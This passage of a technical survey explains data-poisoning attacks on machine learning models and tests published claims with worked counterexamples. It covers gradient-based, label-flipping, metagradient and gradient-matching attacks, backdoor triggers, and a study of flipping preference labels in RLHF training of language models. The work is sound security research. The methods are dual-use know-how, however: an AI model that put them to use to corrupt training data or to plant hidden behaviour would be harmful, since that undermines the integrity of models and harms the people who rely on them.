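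For comparison, a naive attack moved each wine to the nearest point where it would incur no hinge loss under the target model. Both attacks reduced the risk to zero, but the naive attack required an effort of 515, while the gradient method required 370, or 28% less. The gradient method mainly changed alcohol, raising it sharply in the good wines.

The logistic regression experiment used 4,601 emails labelled as spam or not spam, with features such as the percentage of words that are "credit". That word helps to identify spam, and the attacker wants Bob's filter to ignore it. This time Mei and Zhu obtained the target model by setting the "credit" feature to zero in every email and training on the result. That altered data set is itself a successful attack, and they used it as the baseline. Its effort was 390, and the gradient method reduced this by about 40%, to 232. The gradient method's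 attack lowered the frequency of "credit" in spam and raised it in ordinary mail, so the word no longer helped to distinguish them and didn't have to be removed.

When risk and effort are both squared, the best compromise between them always stops slightly short of the target, so a risk of "zero" can only mean close to zero. The scale of the effort is unclear. The formula for the spam experiment is 0.005 times the sum of squared changes, so the baseline's 390 would mean that "credit" made up about 4% of the words in each email (as a root-mean-square average). That is far too high for real mail, so there was presumably some rescaling that the paper doesn't describe. We can use the effort figures to rank two attacks within an experiment, but not to work out how large the changes were.

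The attacker, Alice, is also unrealistic because she can rewrite every email in Bob's training set, including the honest ones, while a real spammer controls only the messages she sends. The method lets Alice restrict the allowed training sets to those that change only her own messages, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### How optimal is "optimal"?

Mei and Zhu call their attacks optimal against a regular convex learner when the attacker has complete knowledge and can change the data by small amounts. They leave discrete changes, such as switching labels, to future work.

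Alice's complete knowledge includes Bob's settings. Both experiments used cross-validation (testing candidate values on held-out data) to fix the learner's C beforehand. A real Bob would probably repeat the cross-validation on the poisoned data and might choose a different C. Costa and colleagues describe experiments by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2021) in which the learned penalty on large weights increased with the number of poisoned points, which pushed the weights towards zero. In the one-weight example, if Bob switches to a penalty of 2, Alice's point at x₂ = 4 gives him a weight of 0.474 instead of 0.5.

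Constraints can break the method even when the learner is convex. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, study learners for traffic systems, which must often respect physical limits. They give a toy learner that picks the smallest ŷ that is at least x and at least −x. The solution is ŷ = |x|, which has no derivative at x = 0. If the clean data point is x = 0 and the attacker wants to maximize x + 2ŷ, she gains 3 per unit by moving right and 1 per unit by moving left, but she has no gradient to follow. Wang and colleagues instead use one-sided derivatives, which exist in both directions. Support vector machines have similar kinks wherever an item reaches the margin.

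The more serious problem is that a convex learner doesn't make Alice's problem convex. In the one-weight example, moving x₂ to either 4 or 0 gives Bob a weight of 0.5. Both moves take the same effort, and the clean value of 2 lies halfway between them. In a convex problem, the point halfway between two best solutions would also be a best solution.

In that case gradient descent still finds one of the two solutions. But suppose that Alice wants a weight of −0.5 and can place x₂ anywhere between −10 and 10 without penalty. Placing it at −2 produces that weight. Gradient descent with small steps starts at 2 and moves right, because that lowers the weight, until it reaches the limit at 10, where the weight is 0.206. To reach −2 it would have to pass x₂ = 1, where the weight rises to 1. All of Mei and Zhu's assumptions hold in this example, yet the method produces a weight with the wrong sign.

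With suitable step sizes, gradient descent is guaranteed to approach the global optimum if Alice's objective is convex in the data. The objective is convex when her risk and effort are convex and the model depends linearly on the numbers she changes, as it does when she changes the responses in a linear regression. If the objective is not convex, she can generally expect only a local optimum, an attack that no small adjustment improves.

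Mei and Zhu say that their support vector machine attack has a convex solution, and they cite their longer 2014 technical report for the proof. For the problem as stated in the conference paper, this can't be true for every data set. Suppose there are two items with one feature each, at 0.75 with label 1 and at −0.75 with label −1, and C and the effort formula are the same as in the wine experiment. Bob learns a weight of 1.333. If Alice wants a weight of 1, she can move the items out to 1 and −1 or in to 0.5 and −0.5. Either attack produces exactly that weight with an effort of 0.00625. The clean data are halfway between the two attacks, but their objective value is 0.056, about nine times as high. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The problem would be convex if the αᵢ stayed constant, since w would then be linear in the features, but the αᵢ change when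 the features do.

Later researchers have treated the method as a local search. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) say that it suffers from bad local optima. They base this on earlier papers and did not run the method themselves, partly because it had no open-source implementation. For attackers who add items, they derive a lower bound on how many additions a given model requires, which shows how far an attack might be from the best one. One of their attacks on a support vector machine trained on income data used 1,866 added items, when at least 1,667 were necessary. An attack on a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s used 1,737, but the bound was only 874, so a much smaller attack may exist. Mei and Zhu's wine and spam attacks have no such bound. Mei and Zhu showed that their attacks took less effort than two simple alternatives,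 but not how much less the best attack would take.

Proving that an attack is the best possible is hard even for simple learners. Costa and colleagues consider an attacker who adds a fixed number of items to the training set of a logistic regression. They rewrite the problem so that its only nonconvex parts are products of two bounded variables, then use a solver that searches for the global optimum. On eight data sets, the solver produced much tighter limits on what any attack could achieve, but it still had difficulty proving an attack optimal. They also report that *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) could solve only toy examples to global optimality. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents provably optimal attacks, including one that flips five labels in a small artificial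 data set. The solver was limited to an hour per problem, and according to the paper, larger problems are often intractable.

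## Choosing which items to add, delete or relabel

Gradient methods depend on small changes, but some of Alice's options are all-or-nothing. She can flip an email's label from "spam" to "not spam" or leave it alone, and she can add or delete a whole record but not part of one. A training set of n items allows 2ⁿ combinations of flips, and the effect of each flip can depend on the others. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried to find the best 20 labels to flip out of 300 by checking all of the more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations. They stopped the program when it still hadn't finished after a month on a twelve-core workstation.

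Alice can avoid this search if her problem has a helpful structure. *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) describes two attacks with such a structure.

### Adding items to a nearest-neighbour classifier

Suppose Bob gives each new item the label of the closest item in his training set. Alice has a pool of candidate items and can add some of them to his data, all with the label "positive". She wants to change as many of his predictions as possible.

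In a small example, every item is a point on a line. Bob has negative examples at 0 and 12 and a positive one at 40. Alice measures her success on eleven test items: two at 2, three at 4, one at 6, three at 8 and two at 10. Bob classifies them all as negative. Alice can add at most two items, each at 2, 6 or 10. An added item changes a test item's label if it is closer to the test item than both of Bob's negative examples are.

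| Added item | Labels changed on its own | Further labels changed if 6 is already there |
|---|---|---|
| at 2 | 6 | 2 |
| at 6 | 7 | – |
| at 10 | 6 | 2 |

The item at 10 is worth less after the item at 6 because the two overlap. A function f is submodular if returns always diminish in this way. For any set S contained in a larger set T, and any item v outside T,

f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T)

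The number of test items whose labels change is submodular, because one nearby addition is enough to change a test item's label and further additions nearby have no more effect on it. This number is also monotone, meaning that adding another item never reduces it.

The greedy algorithm keeps adding whichever item fits the remaining budget and brings the largest increase per unit of budget, until the budget runs out. Here it adds the item at 6 and then one of the others, and together they change nine labels. The best attack adds the items at 2 and 10 and changes all eleven.

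If every item uses the same amount of the budget and f is monotone, submodular and zero for the empty set, the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Because returns diminish, Alice can also bound how much better the best attack could be. Adding 6 and 2 changes nine labels, and the only remaining item would change two more, so no attack within her budget can change more than 11.

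For unequal costs, Mei and Zhu claim a guarantee of 1 − 1/√e, about 39%, but the algorithm as they state it has no such guarantee. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with two items. Say Alice has a budget of 100. One item costs 100 and changes 100 labels, while the other costs 1 and changes two. The algorithm takes the second item because it changes more labels per unit of cost, and the remaining budget of 99 is too small for the first. Taking the better of the greedy result and the best single item fixes this. Tang and colleagues prove that this achieves at least 40.5% of the optimum, and they also repair a flawed proof of the 39% figure. A slower algorithm reaches 63% even with unequal costs, but the number of evaluations it needs grows with the fifth power of the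 number of items.

Every item counts equally towards the budget in Mei and Zhu's nearest-neighbour experiments, so the 63% guarantee applies. One experiment used handwritten 1s and 7s, with a pool of roughly 2,750 images and a budget of 40. There are about 10⁸⁹ ways to choose 40 images from such a pool, but the greedy algorithm needs at most 110,000 evaluations. All 40 images it chose were 7s, which Alice would label "1". They were spread fairly evenly among the 7s, because mislabelling an unusual 7 affects few neighbours, and in a crowded region Bob already has plenty of correctly labelled 7s.

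The 40 images made up less than 1% of the training data and, judging by the plotted results, changed about 4% of Bob's predictions. In a similar experiment with hotel reviews, 40 negative reviews labelled as positive made up about 2% of the data and changed around 14% of predictions. Random additions had far less effect. Mei and Zhu write that the attack "greatly misled" the classifier in both cases, which seems overstated for the digits.

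The guarantee no longer holds after small changes to the problem. If Bob instead takes a majority vote among the three nearest items, adding one item may change nothing while adding two changes the prediction, so the second item has more effect than the first. Deletion has the same problem. If a test item has two negative examples close by, Alice has to delete both before its label changes, so the greedy algorithm assigns no benefit to deleting either one alone.

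### Flipping labels to teach a target model

In Mei and Zhu's other attack, Alice has a target model h* and can only flip labels, at a cost for each. She scores a flip by how much it reduces the target model's loss on the training data:

gᵢ = φ(yᵢ, h*(xᵢ)) − φ(−yᵢ, h*(xᵢ))

where φ is the loss function that Bob's learner uses. For logistic regression this simplifies to gᵢ = −yᵢh*(xᵢ). Alice therefore flips labels that the target model contradicts, and she gains most where it contradicts them most confidently.

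The gains add up, so choosing the flips is the knapsack problem of packing the most value into a limited weight. The problem is NP-hard, but the greedy result falls short of the optimum by less than the gain of the first item that doesn't fit. The shortfall is negligible when there are many flips and each uses little of a large budget.

The problem has become easy because it no longer includes Bob's training. Mei and Zhu acknowledge in a footnote that their score only pushes Bob towards h* and does not guarantee that he will learn it. For example, suppose Bob's model is a single constant, fitted by logistic regression without a penalty to three positive labels and one negative. He learns that an item is positive with probability 75%. Alice wants him to learn 25%, so she should flip two positive labels. But under the target model every item is more likely to be negative, so flipping any of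 the three positive labels has the same gain of about 1.1. If Alice is allowed three flips, the method makes all three, and Bob learns a probability of zero.

Mei and Zhu tested the attack on 699 breast tumour samples, each with nine features and a label of benign or malignant. Bob's models gave the feature "Normal Nucleoli" a positive weight, which associates it with benign tumours. Alice wanted to reverse the sign of that weight and leave the others alone. Each flip had a random cost between 1 and 10, and her budget of 700 allowed about 127 flips at the average cost, or 18% of the labels. For both logistic regression and a support vector machine, the attack moved the weight towards its target much faster than random flips did. The other weights kept their signs and changed by at most 0.2. The score therefore worked well here despite the missing guarantee, but it was compared only with a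 weak baseline. Mei and Zhu say they know of no earlier label-flipping attacks, although their reference list includes the 2012 paper by Xiao and his co-authors.

### Flipping labels to cause errors

Xiao and colleagues consider an Alice who flips training labels to make Bob's support vector machine commit as many errors as possible on new data, rather than to steer it to a target model. They argue that she can't choose the flips by looking only at his current classifier, since each flip may change it. Their heuristic, ALFA, therefore retrains the classifier while choosing which labels to flip.

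ALFA enters every training item twice, once with each label, and gives the two copies weights that add up to 1. The weights can be fractions, which removes the all-or-nothing choice for the time being. ALFA then alternates between two steps:

1. Train a support vector machine on the weighted copies.
2. Keep that machine fixed and move weight to the flipped copies that fit it well but fit Bob's original classifier badly, within the budget.

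The process usually converges within ten rounds, and ALFA then flips the labels whose flipped copies have the most weight. This takes about three seconds for 300 items. Each step lowers ALFA's objective or leaves it unchanged, but the process can stop at a local optimum. Xiao and his co-authors call the result "near-optimal", but they had no optimum to compare it with because they abandoned the exhaustive search.

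They compared ALFA with random flips and with a "furthest-first" rule, which flips the labels of the items furthest from Bob's boundary. The table gives the percentage of the 200 labels that each method had to flip before the classifier did no better than chance. The RBF kernel lets a support vector machine draw a curved boundary.

| Data set and boundary | Random | Furthest-first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|
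| covtype, straight | 37.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 |
| letter, straight | 40.2 | 17.1 | 18.6 |
| covtype, curved | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| letter, curved | 31.0 | 14.1 | 10.9 |

With curved boundaries, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten data sets. With straight boundaries, it needed fewer flips than the furthest-first rule on five, the same number on one and more on four, although the paper claims that ALFA flips fewer labels than the other strategies in both cases. On covtype, four or five flips, among the smallest counts, were enough to ruin the curved classifier, but it was already wrong more than a third of the time before the attack.

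Random label flips are a poor guide to the damage an attacker can do. In one artificial example, flipping 20 of 100 labels at random hardly changed the error rate, while flipping 20 chosen by ALFA raised it from 5.1% to 40.8%. ALFA also seriously degraded a support vector machine designed to tolerate random label errors.

### Hitting a target exactly

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) fills the gap in Mei and Zhu's score for some learners. It studies language models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, where an attacker reverses some of the recorded choices. If the model is log-linear, meaning that its scores are weighted sums of fixed features, each reversal shifts the gradient of the training objective by a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the model's current weights.

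The same is true of logistic regression, where flipping label yᵢ adds yᵢxᵢ to the gradient. In the four-label example, the gradient on the clean data is −2 at Alice's target, and each flipped positive label adds 1. Two flips bring it to zero, so Bob learns the target exactly. A third flip overshoots, raising it to +1.

Alice can now test a set of flips without retraining Bob's model. She needs to find vectors in a known list that add up to a known total. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general, and often none does. She may settle for flips that make the gradient at the target weights close to zero. If the gradient's length there is at most ε and Bob's objective curves upwards by at least m in every direction, his weights end up within ε/m of the target.

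Yang and colleagues also give a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the flip whose vector lines up best with the part of the total still to be reached. It provably finds the right flips if the vectors point in sufficiently different directions. For five flips with vectors of equal length, this guarantee requires the cosine of the angle between any two vectors in the list to be below 1/9 in absolute value. A limit on the cosines can also show that an attack is impossible. If the vectors have length 1 and no cosine exceeds 0.2, any five of them add up to a vector of length at most √(5 + 0.2 × 20) = 3, so no five-flip attack can reach a longer total.

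In a test on 50 real comparisons, the greedy method recovered all seven flipped labels of a hidden attack in about 0.14 milliseconds. However, a solution was certain to exist because the experimenters chose the flips first and derived the target from them. If an attacker starts from the model she wants, a solution may not exist. For neural networks, the shift each flip causes generally depends on the current weights, so the problem no longer reduces to adding fixed vectors.

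### Searching a pool by trial

Even if the learner has no convenient structure, Alice can train it on candidate sets and compare the results. *Machine Teaching as Search* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) treats the choice of a training set from a fixed pool as a path through possible sets. It uses beam search, which keeps the best few sets at each stage and tries to extend each one. Training and evaluating the models took most of the running time. If Alice keeps ten sets at a time and chooses 20 items from a pool of 1,000, she has to train almost 200,000 models.

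The same kind of search can handle deletion if it starts from Bob's full training set and removes an item at each step. The program *poolmate* can search a pool with any learner that can exchange files with it, including learners sensitive to the order of their data. Beam search can miss the best set, though, and it has no general guarantee of getting close, unlike the greedy algorithm for submodular problems.

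### Editing the words in a corpus

Whole-number data don't always require a discrete search. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection of documents. In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the most common kind, a topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document is a mixture of topics. Analysts usually look at the most probable words in each topic. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, ask how an attacker can make analysts see the topics she wants while changing the corpus as little as possible.

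Alice changes n_dw, the number of times word w appears in document d. Computing LDA's topics exactly is impractical, so Bob solves an approximate problem. In its usual form, his solution gives topic k a share r_dwk of the occurrences of word w in document d, and satisfies

λ_kw = η + Σ_d n_dw r_dwk

γ_dk = α + Σ_w n_dw r_dwk

log r_dwk = ψ(γ_dk) + ψ(λ_kw) − ψ(Σ_v λ_kv) + c_dw

Here η and α are small constants, ψ is the digamma function, which is smooth, and c_dw makes the shares add up to 1. Topic k gives word w a probability proportional to λ_kw. These equations are the KKT conditions of Bob's approximate problem. They are smooth in the counts, so Alice can treat the counts as continuous, differentiate the equations and follow the gradient, as she does for logistic regression.

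Suppose a topic is credited with 20 occurrences of "tax" and none of "fraud", and Alice wants "fraud" to rank as high as "tax". If the topic receives 80% of each new occurrence of "fraud", she has to add 25. The shares also shift as she edits the documents, and the derivative of the full system accounts for this.

Unlike logistic regression, LDA has many solutions that satisfy the KKT conditions. Renumbering ten topics gives more than 3.6 million equivalent solutions, and other solutions differ in substance. Bob's result depends on where his algorithm starts, so he may not reach the solution Alice used to compute her gradient. Mei and Zhu claim only to find locally optimal attacks.

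Bob may also use a trained topic model to classify new documents, for example to match papers with reviewers. *EvaLDA* attacks the model at deployment time by altering the new document. Finding the best alteration is again NP-hard.

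## Optimal attacks on neural networks

A neural network, like a topic model, can end up with different weights depending on where its training starts. It lacks both the single solution and the always invertible Hessian that let Alice use her gradient method on logistic regression.

The formula for dθ/dD can fail even for a network with two weights. Suppose the network multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂, and Bob trains it on one item, x = 1 and y = 2, by minimizing ½(w₁w₂ − 2)². Every pair of weights whose product is 2 fits the item perfectly, and the pair Bob reaches depends on where he starts. If he takes small gradient steps from (1, 1), he ends near (1.41, 1.41), but from (2, 0) he ends near (2.20, 0.91). The gradient is also zero at (0, 0), which doesn't fit the item. At every pair that fits, the determinant of the Hessian is w₁²w₂² − 4 = 0, so Alice can't invert the Hessian,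 as the formula requires.

These solutions all make the same predictions, but those of a larger network can differ in their predictions on new inputs, so poison that works on one training run may fail on the next. Size is also an obstacle, since the Hessian of ResNet-18, a common image classifier with about 11 million weights, would have more than 10¹⁴ entries and fill nearly 500 terabytes. Attackers therefore use substitutes for the exact derivative.

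### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training item counted slightly more. Koh and Liang brought the idea to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-Box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). If ε is the extra weight on item z, the estimate is

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

where ℓ is the loss and H the Hessian of Bob's objective. This is the implicit derivative again, but Alice never writes H down. She needs only the product of H⁻¹ and a single vector v, and she can find it by searching for a vector s that satisfies Hs = v. Each step of the search multiplies H by a vector, which takes only a few times as long as computing a gradient.

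The estimate is accurate when Bob's objective is strongly convex. For large neural networks it is not guaranteed to be correct, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. The estimate assumes that the Hessian is invertible, which is false even for the two-weight network, and practical shortcuts for inverting the Hessian usually make the estimate less accurate.

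Researchers were still looking for substitutes that needed less computation in 2026. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses KFAC, which approximates the curvature of each layer by combining two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, and the two smaller ones have a million each. Its poisoning experiments use small classifiers of handwritten digits and photographs. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) attacks agents that learn from a model of their environment. It identifies the linear systems and Hessians as the main difficulty and uses BOME, which needs only first derivatives.

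### Differentiating through the training steps

Alice can also treat Bob's training as one long formula and differentiate it step by step. Suppose Bob fits a single weight to the item x = 1 with response y. He starts at w = 0, minimizes ½(w − y)² and uses a step size of 0.1, so each step gives

w(t+1) = 0.9w(t) + 0.1y

If Alice raises y by a small amount, the weight after T steps rises by 1 − 0.9^T times that amount. After ten steps the factor is 0.65. The implicit formula gives 1, which is correct only if Bob trains until the weight stops changing. Differentiating through the training steps gives the right factor for the model Bob has when he stops, and it doesn't require a convex objective or an invertible Hessian.

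The difficulty is memory, because the usual method works backwards from the last training step and needs the intermediate results of every earlier one. Engstrom and colleagues say that a naive version would need terabytes even for a toy classifier of handwritten digits. Muñoz-González and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, saved memory by running the training backwards to recover earlier weights instead of storing them. But many common training algorithms can't be reversed exactly, and rounding errors cause problems for those that can.

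*MetaPoison* (Huang and Geiping, 2020) avoids the long calculation by looking only a few steps ahead. In the one-weight example, looking two steps ahead gives a factor of 0.19 instead of 0.65. This factor is too small but has the right direction, though in a neural network the steps left out could change the direction too. The approximation was still good enough for a practical attack. Earlier attacks with correctly labelled images had worked only when the victim fine-tuned an existing network. MetaPoison also worked on networks trained from scratch, and its images successfully poisoned models trained by Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose model Alice can't inspect.

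### Matching gradients

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) matches gradients instead of differentiating through training. Suppose Alice wants Bob's classifier to mistake one particular photograph of a plane for a ship. If she put that photograph in the training set with the label "ship", each training step would push the weights along a certain gradient. But the wrong label would be obvious, so she slightly alters other, correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in the same direction. When Bob trains on them, his classifier gets nearly the same updates as it would from the mislabelled plane.

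Alice computes both gradients on her own network and measures their agreement by the cosine of the angle between them. The attack doesn't require her to compute a Hessian of the weights or simulate Bob's whole training run. According to Geiping, it was the first to cause a chosen misclassification in modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet collection of photographs.

The cosine does not depend on the gradients' lengths, so a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) matches one of (3, 4) perfectly but moves the weights only a tenth as far. The match also holds only at the weights where Alice computed it, and Bob's weights keep changing. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) stress in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* that retraining is not guaranteed to produce Alice's target model.

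### Metagradients through a whole run

By 2025 it was practical to compute the exact derivative through a complete training run, which Engstrom and colleagues call a metagradient. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves Bob's weights at a few points in the run and recreates the others by repeating the training from the nearest earlier saved point. It divides the run into k segments, works through them from last to first, and divides each one again when it needs the steps inside. For T steps it stores on the order of k log_k T sets of weights and takes 1 + log_k T times as many training steps as an ordinary run. With 1,024 steps and k = 32, that is roughly 64 saved sets and three runs' worth of training, plus the computation of the derivatives. The repeated steps must match the originals exactly, so the algorithm fixes the order of the data and every other source of randomness.

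Even exactly computed metagradients can be useless. For ordinary training procedures, they were often infinite, and a small change to the data could reverse their direction. Engstrom and colleagues therefore looked for "metasmooth" procedures. They tested each procedure by moving the training data two small steps in the same direction and checking whether the weights moved in the same directions both times. Wider networks did better on this test, as did networks that normalize signals before the nonlinear layers and scale down their final output. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly.

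One poisoning experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with 40,000 for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing. The attacker could alter 1,000 training images, or 2.5%, and change their labels. Each round of the attack trained a new network from random weights on reshuffled data, computed the metagradient of its loss on validation images, and moved the poisoned images in the direction that raised the loss. Test accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, while the previous best attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same limits. A single-layer network reached 83% on the clean data.

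The attacker in this test had an advantage because the victim used the metasmooth procedure. When the experimenters trained a standard network on the same poisoned images, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. Most of the damage therefore carried over to a learner the attack was not designed for, although that learner had a related architecture and was trained on the same data.

The pixel values had to be valid, but the images didn't have to look natural, so the result is little evidence of what an attacker could do if a human reviewed the images. The attack is still a local search, with no estimate of how much more damage the best 1,000 images would do. REPLAY can handle models with billions of parameters, but Engstrom and colleagues used it at that scale to choose good training data, not to poison it.

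### Aiming at a target model

The metagradient attack raises Bob's error without specifying which model he should learn. Model-targeted attacks keep the two stages of Mei and Zhu's method, in which Alice first chooses a target model and then looks for data that teach it to Bob.

Suya and colleagues build the poison one item at a time. Alice trains a model on the clean data and the poison added so far. She then searches all possible items for the one on which this model's loss most exceeds the target model's, adds it, and repeats. She doesn't have to decide in advance how many items to use. If the loss is convex and training is suitably regularized, the largest remaining gap in loss after T additions is at most a constant multiple of (log T)/T, so Bob's model approaches the target.

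Their lower bound on the number of items follows from Bob's rule. He settles on the target only if no other model has a lower total loss on the clean and added data. If another model's total loss on the clean data is 100 lower than the target's, and each added item can reduce that gap by at most 2, Alice needs at least 50 items. The convergence proof does not extend to neural networks, because their loss isn't convex. Alice could run the same loop on one, but she couldn't be sure of finding the best model or the worst item at each step.

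Lu and colleagues ask which target models a given amount of poison can reach. They call a model reachable if its average gradient on the mixed data can be zero:

g(clean) + ε·g(poison) = 0

Here ε is the number of poisoned items per clean item, and both gradients are taken at the target weights. For least squares, one item can have a gradient of any size, so even a tiny share of poison is enough if the data are unbounded. This is why adding a single point at 101 could shift the average of 100 others to 1.

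Logistic regression resists more. Let t be an item's score under the target model, multiplied by its label. The item's pull towards the target is t/(1 + eᵗ), which is small both when t is near zero and when t is large, because the target model then already classifies the item confidently. The pull never exceeds 0.278, whatever item Alice invents. She therefore needs

ε ≥ τ = w·g(clean)/0.278

if w·g(clean) is positive, where w is the target model.

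For example, suppose Bob has 100 clean items, all with x = 1 and a positive label, and his model is a single weight. Alice wants him to learn a negative weight, because any negative weight makes the model misclassify every clean item. At w = −1 the clean gradient is −0.731, so τ is 0.731/0.278 = 2.63 and she needs 263 poisoned items. At w = −0.1 the gradient is −0.525, so τ is only 0.19 and 19 items are enough. However, this target requires poisoned items at about x = −12.8, so a limit on the size of x could rule it out.

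For neural networks, an attack that stays below the threshold can't reach its target, but one that exceeds it may still fail. Lu and colleagues tested this with an attack called Gradient Canceling. They first made a bad model to use as the target by directly overwriting part of a trained network's weights. They then adjusted the poisoned images, without changing the labels, until the gradient from the poisoned data came as close as possible to canceling the gradient from the clean data at those weights. Because the target stays fixed, this step requires no retraining.

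The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method removed when the poison amounted to 3% of the clean data. The fifth column shows the accuracy lost from overwriting the weights, which the attack was meant to reproduce.

| Data and network | Clean accuracy | Gradient Canceling | Gradient matching | Overwritten weights | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, small network | 99.1% | 9.6 | 2.0 | 24.8 | 0.98 |
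| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 13.7 | 6.0 | 21.7 | 1.29 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.7% | 13.2 | 5.5 | 24.8 | 1.08 |

To reach the CIFAR-10 target, Alice would need at least 129 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. At that level, the attack lowered accuracy by 20.0 points, close to the target's 21.7-point drop. A poisoning ratio of 3% was enough to lower it by 13.7 points. The threshold limits which exact model Alice can teach, but an attacker who only wants to cause errors can do much of the damage below it.

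These losses also depended on images with invalid pixel values. When Lu and colleagues kept the pixel values within the range of the clean digits, the loss fell from 9.6 points to 5.9 for the small network and by half for logistic regression. In Engstrom and colleagues' own comparison, Gradient Canceling caused a loss of less than one point, which they attribute to the same restriction.

### How much depends on the test

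Small changes in an experiment can affect the results as much as the choice of attack. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reran four published attacks under common conditions and then changed one condition at a time. One of the attacks, feature collision, alters images until the network represents them almost exactly like the target image. Another, convex polytope, surrounds the target's representation with those of several poisoned images.

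The two attacks succeeded 92% and 88% of the time in settings close to those of the original experiments, which used the Adam training algorithm and no data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images). When Schwarzschild and colleagues switched to stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for image classifiers, and added augmentation, their success rates fell to 51% and 19%. The success rate of a backdoor attack with a hidden trigger fell from 69% to 18% when the victim used ResNet-18 instead of a variant of an older network. Some supposedly inconspicuous images were badly distorted, including an unrecognizable cat. Every attack got weaker under a tighter limit on changes to the images.

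They also object to comparing attacks by the percentage of data poisoned, because the same percentage can produce very different success rates on data sets of different sizes, and earlier papers used many sizes. They propose a standard benchmark that fixes the data, the networks and the limit on changes to each image.

Later tests addressed part of this criticism. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient matching to ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned. They chose 100 test photographs of planes and tried to make the networks misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes, with eight random starts per attempt. The average success rate was 79%, so the attack doesn't depend on one lucky training run.

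Success rates varied widely around that average. The attack succeeded on all eight starts for about 59% of the 900 combinations of photograph and false class, and on three or fewer for 17%. Xu and colleagues could predict much of this variation without running an attack. They trained clean networks from many random starts and recorded how often each photograph was classified correctly during training. Attacks on photographs that these networks often misclassified had an average success rate of about 94%. For photographs that the networks almost always classified correctly, the rate fell as low as 47% for some classes. An attacker who needs one particular photograph misclassified may therefore have a much lower chance of success than the published average.

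All of these attempts were white-box. Xu and colleagues note that the attacks perform much worse when the attacker has to prepare the poison on a substitute model. MetaPoison's success against a commercial service shows that such transfer can work, but one demonstration doesn't establish how often it does.

### Noise from an autoregressive process

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, poison image classifiers without solving an optimization problem over training. "Autoregressive" in the title refers to the process that generates the noise they add to the images, not to the victim models.

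The attacker controls a whole data set and wants to make it useless for training. She might, for example, host photographs that a company could scrape without permission. She gives each class its own autoregressive processes, one per colour channel. Each process starts with random values at the edges of an image and fills in the rest by sliding a three-by-three window across it, computing the ninth value in the window as a weighted sum of the other eight. She then scales the noise down until it is hard to see. The noise differs from image to image but follows the same rules within a class.

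A one-dimensional version shows why a network can easily pick up the rule. With weights 0.5 and 0.5, a process that starts with 1 and 3 continues 2, 2.5, 2.25. Multiplying any three consecutive values by 0.5, 0.5 and −1 and adding the results always gives zero. Noise made with other weights generally gives a different result. Convolutional networks are built from small sliding filters of this kind, so they can identify the class from the noise instead of learning what a plane or a ship looks like. This shortcut doesn't help on clean test images, which have no such noise.

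A ResNet-18 trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images reached only 11.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with 93.6% after normal training and 10% for random guessing. The same ten sets of autoregressive processes also ruined classifiers of house numbers and of larger photographs. A leading optimized attack needed about six hours on four GPUs to generate its CIFAR-10 noise and reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 16.8%.

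Much of this power comes from altering every training image. If Bob has clean images for 5% of the data set, he gets 75% accuracy from those alone and 63% if he adds the poisoned remainder. With 40% clean, the poison lowers his accuracy only from 91% to 88%. He can also use adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately disturbed images. With large enough disturbances, accuracy on the poisoned data recovers to 81%, the same as adversarial training gives on clean data.

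## Steering a fixed forecaster through its recent inputs

If Alice can't access Bob's training data, or arrives after he has finished training, she may still be able to change his forecasts by falsifying the fresh inputs he needs for each one. Alfeld and colleagues (2016) showed how to compute the best such deployment-time attack on a linear autoregressive model. This is easier than computing the best poisoning attack because Bob doesn't retrain in response to Alice's changes, so the problem isn't bilevel.

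### Forecasts as weighted sums of recent values

In the one-week example, Bob used weights of 0.5 and −0.6 to turn Monday's 1 and Tuesday's 2 into forecasts of 0.4, −1 and −0.74. If m and u stand for Monday's and Tuesday's values, substituting each forecast into the next gives

Wednesday = −0.6m + 0.5u

Thursday = −0.3m − 0.35u

Friday = 0.21m − 0.475u

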